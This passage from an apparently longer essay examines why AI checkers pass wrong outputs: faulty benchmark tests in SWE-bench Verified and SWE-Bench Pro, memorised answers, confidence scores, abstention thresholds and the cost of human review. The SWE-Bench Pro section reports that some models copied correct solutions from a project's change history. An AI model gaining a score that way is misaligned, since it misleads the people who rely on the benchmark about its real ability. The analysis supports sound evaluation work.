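A stronger checker is usually a newer model, and its training data may have included text about the test items. If so, it has different evidence as well as more skill. General knowledge, such as the fuel rule for aircraft, is less of a problem because the model can also apply it to new cases, whereas a remembered answer helps only with that test item. Hints in the material cause a similar problem. In Zietsman's experiment, for example, the docstrings contained the convention that the code broke.

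Added context can also give away the answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) asked models to grade answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance. On questions that GPT-4o could not answer, its agreement score with human graders was 0.21 without a reference answer, 0.24 with a reference it had written, and 0.67 with one written by a person. Most of these questions already contained everything needed to work out the answer, so the human reference mostly spared GPT-4o that work rather than supplying missing context. To avoid giving away the answer, the team should add only the missing fact and leave the checker to work out the verdict. For the film request, that means adding "the budget applies only to thrillers" rather than the correct query.

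The opposite mistake is to add context, see no difference, and conclude that no context was missing. *Judging Against the Reference* reports that models often disregard a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. A checker might do the same with a house rule that differs from common practice. The team can test this by asking the checker to state the rule before giving a verdict, but a checker that can repeat the rule may still fail to apply it.

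If the labels are wrong, neither step gives a reliable result. Krumdick and colleagues examined 40 reference answers in the popular benchmark MT-Bench and found that 15 were incorrect or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3. A checker that correctly accepted 3 would be scored as making a false accept, and improving the checker would not remove that apparent error.

Adding a faulty reference can cause errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes 26 answers that were wrong according to the reference labels but that human annotators judged factually correct. Models given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while models given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. The references were mostly incomplete, so a correct answer could fail to match any of them.

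Experts sometimes disagree on a label. Krumdick and colleagues had three people grade each answer and dropped the 13% of cases where the graders reached no consensus or were mostly unsure. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the test can no longer detect errors of taste or legitimate disagreement. If the team keeps such cases and labels them by majority vote, some will look like errors that no checker can catch. Guerdan and colleagues have raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, which lets the team keep these cases and count them separately.

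Small differences between a checker's results can also arise by chance. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent the same 293 requests to the same model twice, with settings meant to make its answers repeatable, 20 verdicts changed, 11 of them from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A team should therefore run the unchanged checker at least twice before it credits a few corrected errors to a better checker or to added context.

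A correct answer doesn't prove that the evidence was sufficient. According to *Sufficient Context* (2024), models sometimes answer correctly when the documents provided don't contain the answer, for instance because the documents fill a gap in the model's knowledge.

### SWE-bench Verified and its faulty tests

The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems that OpenAI released in 2024, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

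OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. A model attempting a problem sees the description and the code but not the tests.

In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow because they required one way of writing the solution. One problem, from the code-checking tool pylint, involves changing a program that draws diagrams of code so that it takes account of type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name but the problem description never mentions. A working solution that calls the function something else fails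 before the tests check what it does.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description did not ask for. For example, one change to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate faults in the function `nthroot_mod`. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, a missing solution of zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of the 138 problems had other faults.

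The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the best model's 80.9%. The slow progress might therefore have been almost entirely due to the tests. Most of these problems could be fixed by repairing the tests or the description, since the models were already producing working code.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description does not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The model had learned about the real change during training, which gave it the context missing from the description.

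To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of the original description or solution for some problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash repeated details of the description and the corrected code. Someone who saw only the scores could have taken such successes as evidence that the descriptions were sufficient. A new model that had not memorized this material would fail the same problems, however well it could program.

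### SWE-Bench Pro and the use of the repository

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, presented a Claude-assisted audit of 100 of the newer benchmark's problems. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the requested feature. For example, one problem is to add a way to register without an email address, but every test supplies an address. Another test wrongly treats the number 3 as failing the condition "is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4", so a correct program fails.

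OpenAI published its own audit in July 2026. Scores on the benchmark's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so no plateau had raised suspicion. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter examined the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 problems, which then went through two separate reviews.

In one review, OpenAI had AI agents investigate each problem with access to the project's repository. The agents could read the surrounding code, run the tests and study how models had failed. OpenAI wanted them to separate true underspecification from ambiguity that a programmer can resolve from the project. Reading the code can reveal the project's conventions, but not the name of a function that didn't exist yet, such as `get_annotation`. After several investigations of each problem, a researcher made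 the final judgement. The review found 200 broken problems, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged problem and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. The two reviews differed most on tests that covered too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents named it in 4.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither review looked at the 445 problems the filter passed.

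Some task descriptions plainly contradicted their hidden tests. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asked for one space and the test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

The best score was 80.3%, but the maximum would have been 72.6% if all the broken problems, 27.4% of the total, had been impossible. Some broken problems had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass, but even if models passed all of those, the maximum would be about 77%. Some of the others may have been hard but solvable. Memory could have helped again, and The Decoder reports that some models copied the right solution from a project's record of past changes. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped the benchmark in June for that reason. Overly strict tests lower scores, while memory, copying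 and lax tests raise them, so the share of failed problems can't be used to estimate an error floor.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that OpenAI published the findings of both audits but not its label for each problem. Other researchers therefore can't easily recalculate scores on the sound problems alone. He argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements of its tests, and a second score for any cleaner subset.

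### Estimating a floor from repeated verdicts

Han shows that a small number of verdicts is enough to estimate how alike they are, but not how high the ceiling is. This limits a test that may seem easier, which is to run the same checker repeatedly on outputs known to be wrong and count the errors it always passes. In his simulations with 4,000 items, the estimated correlation was 0.27 with two verdicts per item and almost exactly the true value of 0.30 with three or more.

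Estimating the ceiling takes far more verdicts. An error with a 97% chance of passing each check has an 86% chance of passing five in a row, so five checks barely distinguish it from an error that always passes. Its chance of passing 50 in a row is only 22%. With 50 verdicts per error, Han's method could tell the two kinds apart. It correctly estimated that 10% of errors always passed in one simulation and that none did in the other, but this took 200,000 verdicts.

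Finding rare blind spots also requires a large number of different errors. If one error in 100 is of a kind the checker always passes, a sample of 100 errors has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind, and running the checker again on the same sample can't reveal the blind spot. Han notes that the errors must come from the generator the team uses, because a checker may be good at finding other models' mistakes but poor at finding that generator's.

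The team also needs verdicts on right outputs, because verdicts on wrong outputs alone can be misleading in another way. Suppose a checker has no information about which users meant thrillers only, and each check accepts any film query at random 70% of the time. Only 17% of the wrong queries would pass five checks in a row, so the checks would seem to remove most of the errors. But only 17% of the right queries would pass too, so the same share of the accepted queries would be wrong as before.

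To find out why an error passes, the team would have to change the checker and the evidence separately, because even an unlimited number of verdicts would not show the cause.

### Sorting the 20 errors

In the first section's example, 20 of the 875 accepted outputs were wrong. The table shows how a two-step test might sort those 20 errors, using invented numbers and finer categories than the previous section's split of 12 and 8. The last column gives the residual error rate after each remedy in turn, assuming the remedies cause no new false rejects.

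| Why the checker passed the error | Errors | Remedy | Errors left among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was too weak | 5 | A stronger checker with the same evidence | 15 of 870 (1.7%) |
| It lacked the project's files | 9 | Access to the files | 6 of 861 (0.7%) |
| It did not know what the user meant | 4 | A question to the user | 2 of 857 (0.2%) |
| Experts do not agree on the right answer | 2 | A rule about whose view decides | Depends on the rule |

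With the original evidence, the floor would be at most 1.7%, since an even better checker might catch some of the remaining 15. With access to the files, it would be at most 0.7%. The last two outputs may not be errors. If the team adopted a rule that made both acceptable, the original count would be 18.

No published study seems to provide such a breakdown for real outputs that a checker had accepted. Pavlíček and colleagues come closest for fact-checking, but they used benchmark claims and warn that their categories don't establish causes. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) sorts a model's 100 worst forecasts of whether mergers would succeed, and attributes 60 of them to missing, outdated or incorrect context. In one case, the model gave a 65% chance of success to a deal that failed, without the information that two shareholder advisory firms had recommended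 against it. But no checker had accepted these forecasts, and GPT-5 assigned the causes, which is weaker evidence than rerunning each forecast with the missing fact added.

Better breakdowns may be scarce partly because they require so much human review. At a residual error rate of 2.3%, people would have to examine about 875 accepted outputs to find 20 errors, which is still a small sample. If a stronger checker caught 5 of those 20, the true share of errors it can catch could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%.

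## What an error floor means for using AI output without human review

In the invented example, a stronger checker and access to the project's files left 6 errors among 861 accepted outputs, or 0.7%. Four came from misreading what the user meant, and the other two depend on a point that experts dispute. Most teams have to decide how to use AI output before anyone has sorted its errors this carefully. An error rate of 0.7% may be good enough for a single answer, but agents often do jobs with many steps, each building on the one before.

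Suppose a job has 20 steps and one wrong step spoils the result. If each accepted step has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is

(1 − 6/861)²⁰ ≈ 0.87,

so about 13% of jobs fail. With 100 steps, half of them fail. To bring the failure rate for 20-step jobs down to 1%, the team would need an error rate of about 1 in 2,000 per step.

The calculation assumes that errors in different steps are independent, but errors from missing context probably aren't. An agent that has misread the user's purpose may get several steps of that job wrong without affecting other jobs. If every failed job had errors in all 20 steps, only 0.7% of jobs would fail. The failure rate can't exceed 20 times 0.7%, or about 14%, however the errors cluster, so 13% is close to the worst case. A team can get a better figure by counting failed jobs directly.

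Catching errors early also helps. If the user checks the work after step 10 and corrects every error so far, only errors in the last ten steps can make the job fail, and the failure rate falls to about 7%. The user also has to correct everything that depends on a wrong step, so a mistake in step 3 may mean redoing steps 4 through 10.

The checker also refused 139 of the original 1,000 outputs. At that rate, a 20-step job would average almost three refusals. If a person handled every refusal, 95% of these jobs would need human help at least once. If the agent instead retries until an output passes, the job can finish unattended, but each retry is another chance for a wrong output to pass.

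### When to send a case to a person

In 1970, C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* analysed when a machine that recognises patterns, such as printed characters, should decline to give an answer. In its simplest form, the resulting rule for escalation is to send a case to a person when

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a review.

If an error costs $500 and a review costs $5, a person should review any output with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. The 861 outputs average 0.7%. Reviewing them all would cost $4,305 and save at most $3,000, so releasing them without review would be cheaper. But if the $500 is the cost of a failed 20-step job, the expected loss is $65 per job, and reviewing the finished work is worthwhile even at $50.

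This version of the rule assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share *d*, the threshold becomes

cost of a review / (*d* × cost of an error).

If reviewers catch half the errors, the threshold for reviewing a single output rises from 1% to 2%, and the $50 review of a finished job no longer pays because it saves only about $33. If reviewers also send back 2% of the correct outputs, at a cost of $50 each, the threshold for a single output rises further, to about 2.4%.

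A reviewer with no more context than the checker may catch none of the errors in cases like the film request. Then *d* is zero, and spending the $5 saves nothing, however much an error costs.

### Confidence scores and missing context

To apply the rule to individual cases, the team needs to estimate each one's chance of error, usually from the model's confidence score. Such scores are *calibrated* if, for example, 90% of the outputs with a score of 90% are right. Calibration isn't enough, because a checker that gave every accepted output in the example a score of 99.3% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help anyone choose which outputs to review.

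A confidence score is useful only if it is lower for wrong outputs than for right ones. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this by comparing the confidence that models stated for right and wrong answers on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time for Anthropic's Sonnet and 68% for Google's Gemini, compared with the 50% expected from random scores.

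Reviewing the least confident outputs can save money even with a moderate score like Sonnet's. If the scores for right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, the least confident tenth would contain about a third of the errors. In the running example, reviewing those 86 outputs would cost $430 and could prevent two errors costing $1,000.

But a model's confidence score reflects only the ambiguities that the model detects. A checker that detects both readings of the film request might put its confidence at 70%, and the rule would send the case to a person. A checker that misses the thrillers-only reading might put it at 99%. If the scores were no better than guessing for errors of this kind, the same 86 reviews would include 0.6 errors on average and save $300, less than they cost. Shi and colleagues chose questions with reliable reference answers, so their figures may overstate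 how well the scores work for errors about a user's unstated intentions.

They also used confidence to choose between a model's answer and the majority answer of three people. Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time and the human majority 62.5%, but the two got different questions wrong, so a perfect chooser would have reached 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of data set, score and method, the actual choosers averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. That average overstates their performance, because it uses whichever selection rule did best on the test questions in each combination.

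### Abstention with a statistical guarantee

A designer can set the threshold from labelled examples rather than assuming the model's confidence scores are accurate. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) do this for models that judge which of two responses is better. The user picks a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%.

The method then needs a few hundred pairs that people have already judged. It starts with a very high confidence threshold, so the judge answers only the clearest cases, and calculates how high the true rate of disagreement with people could plausibly be. It lowers the threshold step by step and stops before that upper limit exceeds 10%. On new cases, the judge answers if its confidence meets the threshold. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger and more expensive model with its own threshold. If no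 model meets its threshold, the system gives no verdict.

Jung and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries, using 500 judged examples to set the thresholds, and repeated the test 1,000 times with different random splits of the data. The table shows the results for a target of 90% agreement.

| Method | Share of cases judged | Share of runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
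| GPT-4 judges when its own confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 with a threshold fitted to the examples, without a safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Jung and colleagues' chain of three models | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The safety margin explains most of the difference between the last two rows, since both left more than 40% of the cases undecided. On a harder set of chatbot conversations, the chain reached a target of 80% agreement while judging 79.1% of cases. GPT-4 almost never reached that target when it had to judge every case.

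The method works better if the confidence scores are informative. In one test, GPT-4's usual scores were too high by around 20 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues therefore prompted the model five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the results. This cut the error in the scores to 9.5 points. Using random labels instead of people's real preferences still cut it to 11.3 points, so most of the gain seems to have come from varying the prompt.

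The guarantee covers the average over the cases that the system judges, as long as new cases resemble the examples. It holds with 90% probability for the particular set of examples a team collects. This is stronger than the guarantee from Gui and colleagues (2024), which Jung and colleagues note controls the error only on average over many such sets. But neither guarantee covers each type of case separately, so the system can meet its target even if it is always wrong on one rare type.

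The guarantee's main limitation is that "right" means agreement with the majority of the human annotators. If the annotators see only the film request, most of them may approve the query that limits both genres, and a judge that also approves it will count as correct. The guarantee could then hold even if 30% of users get the wrong films. To cover missing context, the labels would have to come from people who know what each user wanted.

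Verifying a low error rate takes many such labels. If 0.7% of a team's accepted outputs were wrong, the team would typically need about 1,800 labelled outputs to show with 90% confidence that the rate was below 1%. An organisation with a stable, high-volume task could collect that many, but a team whose project changes every month might have to start again before it finished.

### What human reviewers miss

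A person who knows the job can supply facts that the checker lacks, but an outsider often can't. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), people took the place of an AI agent and did office work in an organisation new to them. Working alone, they met 39.6% of the checks on their work and fully passed 6.2% of their workdays. Of the 286 missed checks they explained, they said they would have met, or probably would have met, 204 in their own job. They may have overestimated this number. With an AI assistant, they met about 20 percentage points more of the checks, so unfamiliarity wasn't the only difficulty.

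People can also find it hard to apply a rule they can read. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four automated evaluators with human labels on the work of AI agents. On whether an agent had complied with policy, the evaluators matched the human labels an estimated 60–67% of the time, while always answering "compliant" would have matched them 69% of the time. The differences are within the margin of error, but there is no sign that any evaluator did better than always answering "compliant". The human annotators also found the question difficult, so some labels may be doubtful.

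Reviewers who do have the context still struggle when errors are rare. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, who studies how people work with automated systems and is based at Georgia Tech, compares checking AI output with airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones because it's easy to conclude that a rare threat isn't there. She adds that, while a writer usually knows when a draft is finished, reviewers have no obvious point at which to stop because they don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like.

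At an error rate of 0.7%, a reviewer sees about one wrong output in 143. Feigh also cites evidence that people become less vigilant when automation usually performs well. So as automated checkers improve, reviewers may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, which raises the threshold at which a review is worth the effort. A team can measure that share by adding known errors to the review queue, if they are as subtle as the real ones.

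Help from a model doesn't necessarily fix this. In Shi and colleagues' study, groups of three people working without help gave the right answer to 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong. When Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order, the figure was 20.6%. Gemini's help, which divided each task into parts and filled in most of them, was associated with a similar drop, from 36.2% to 21.8%. People did better with help on the questions the models got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

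Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the drop. In addition, the raters were paid online workers answering difficult questions, not experts reviewing their own organisation's work. Still, a team that measured only its reviewers' overall accuracy would not notice if the reviewers were correcting fewer of the model's mistakes.

Checking also takes time. Feigh cites a randomised trial by METR in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, although they believed they had been faster. The extra time includes writing prompts and waiting for answers as well as checking them, and current tools may give a different result. When people find an error, they also have to correct it and check again, and Feigh cites research showing that they are less likely to fix a mistake if the fix takes more work.

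### How much review happens now

Many organisations already release some AI output without human review. In a July 2026 survey of 75 senior marketing leaders at large British organisations, 27% said they always reviewed AI output before using it and 12% said they rarely or almost never did (Salivio, 2026, *UK marketers fail to check AI outputs, survey finds*). The survey is small and covers one occupation, but it suggests most of these leaders use some AI output without reviewing it.

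Some business leaders use a second AI system to check the first. Woollacott (2026) describes this practice in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, which reports on a survey of British business leaders by the research company GWI. AI was an everyday tool for 81% of them, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Reported consequences included customer complaints (35%) and financial losses (26%). The survey doesn't show whether a second AI system had approved those insights, or whether a person could have caught the errors in time.

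A second system is more likely to catch large failures than small ones. In *CoworkerBench*, judges detected a failed run in 82% of readings if the agent had failed at least four checks, but in only 32% if it had failed one, which was the case in most failed runs. The benchmark's own judge had the list of checks, which contained what somebody in the organisation would have known to look for, and it agreed with a human reviewer more often than two reviewers agreed with each other.

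People remain heavily involved in software development at leading AI companies. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reported that, according to Google's chief executive in April 2026, AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. The article also reported that engineers still had to approve this code. In October, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work.

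The 88% isn't a rate of errors or reviews, because someone who steers an agent supplies context before any checker sees the result, and an engineer may still have approved the other 12% of changes. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Neither company's figure shows how often people supplied a missing fact and how often they made up for an agent's lack of skill.

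### Three policies

The most cautious policy is to have a person review everything of consequence. This doesn't depend on the system recognising its own gaps, which helps when confidence scores are high for the outputs that need attention. Some evidence also suggests that people make better second checkers than another model. In Shi and colleagues' study, the errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for the errors of Sonnet and Gemini.

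Feigh also argues that workers who have to answer for the result need the time, training and authority to check it. A reviewer with 30 seconds per case can sign off as the procedure requires but won't catch much. Human review suits work where errors have very serious consequences or can't be undone, the volume is low enough for careful reading, and the reviewers know the case. A doctor who has examined the patient can check a treatment plan much better than a colleague who sees only the plan.

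Another policy is to use people only where they know something that the system doesn't. Fahn and Li, in an essay published by the University of Hong Kong, argue that line-by-line review no longer scales for code written by AI. They say successful teams move the checking earlier, by having people define the specifications, constraints and tests. This uses people's knowledge of what the work is for, and each requirement they write applies to every later output. For work that nobody can specify formally, Fahn and Li want firms to reward employees for catching subtle errors.

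Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, gives a mathematical case for selective review. In his model, a cheap screen looks at *K* items and people carefully check *B* of them. The most that screening can add, compared with checking items at random, grows in proportion to

√(*JKB*),

where *J* is the number of bits of information that the screen provides about whether an item is worth checking. With the same reviewers and the same quality of screen, screening four times as many items can therefore double the added benefit. But if the screen can't tell which outputs lack context, *J* is zero for those errors, and selective review is no better than a random sample.

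A written rule may select cases better than the model's confidence does. For example, a team could require asking the user whenever a condition in a request might apply to one item or to several, as in the film request. The table compares some policies for the 861 outputs, on the assumption that such a rule picks out 50 requests, including the four the generator misread, and that the users' answers correct all four. Each question or review costs $5, and reviewers catch half the errors they see. The two disputed outputs count as errors.

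| Policy | Cost of questions and reviews | Errors left | Total if an error costs $500 | Total if an error costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | $0 | 6 | $3,000 | $60,000 |
| Review everything | $4,305 | 3 | $5,805 | $34,305 |
| Ask about the 50 requests | $250 | 2 | $1,250 | $20,250 |
| Ask about the 50 and review the rest | $4,305 | 1 | $4,805 | $14,305 |

Asking about the 50 requests is the cheapest policy when an error costs $500. At $10,000 per error, reviewing the rest is also worthwhile. The benefit of asking selectively depends on how accurately the rule identifies cases that need context. At $500 per error, preventing four errors saves $2,000, so asking would cost more than it saved if the rule selected more than 400 requests. Selective review therefore suits high-volume work in which someone can predict where context will be missing and can reach the person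 who has it.

The third policy is to release the output and correct mistakes afterwards. It works best in cases like the phone answer at the start, where the user replies that they meant landlines and gets a new answer within seconds. No reviewer could have supplied that fact as easily as the user did. Releasing the answer was also a way of asking which kind of phone the user meant, without requiring a reply from users who meant mobile phones.

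People make errors too. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) quotes the software executive Dan Adika, who argues that if AI is wrong 1% of the time and people are wrong 10% of the time, the AI's errors get all the attention. His numbers are hypothetical, but a fair comparison has to include the errors people would make without AI. It should also include how far each error spreads, because one system can repeat the same misreading for thousands of users before anyone corrects it.

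The cost of releasing AI output without review depends on how often users notice the errors. Suppose an error costs $20 if the user spots it quickly and $500 if nobody does. If users spot 90% of errors, the average error costs $68, and a $5 review that catches every error is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above about 7%. If users spot half of them, the average error costs $260 and the threshold falls to about 2%. At an error rate of 0.7%, releasing the output without review is cheaper in both cases.

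Those figures don't apply to errors that show no sign. A research experiment with the wrong control runs normally, as Liu and colleagues observed, and its result may affect later decisions before anyone rereads the design. A payment or a deleted file may also be impossible to recover. A team can sometimes make a release easier to reverse by starting small. If the online shop had tried its retry module on 1% of customers and compared the charges with the orders, it could have found the double payments while there were few enough to refund by hand.
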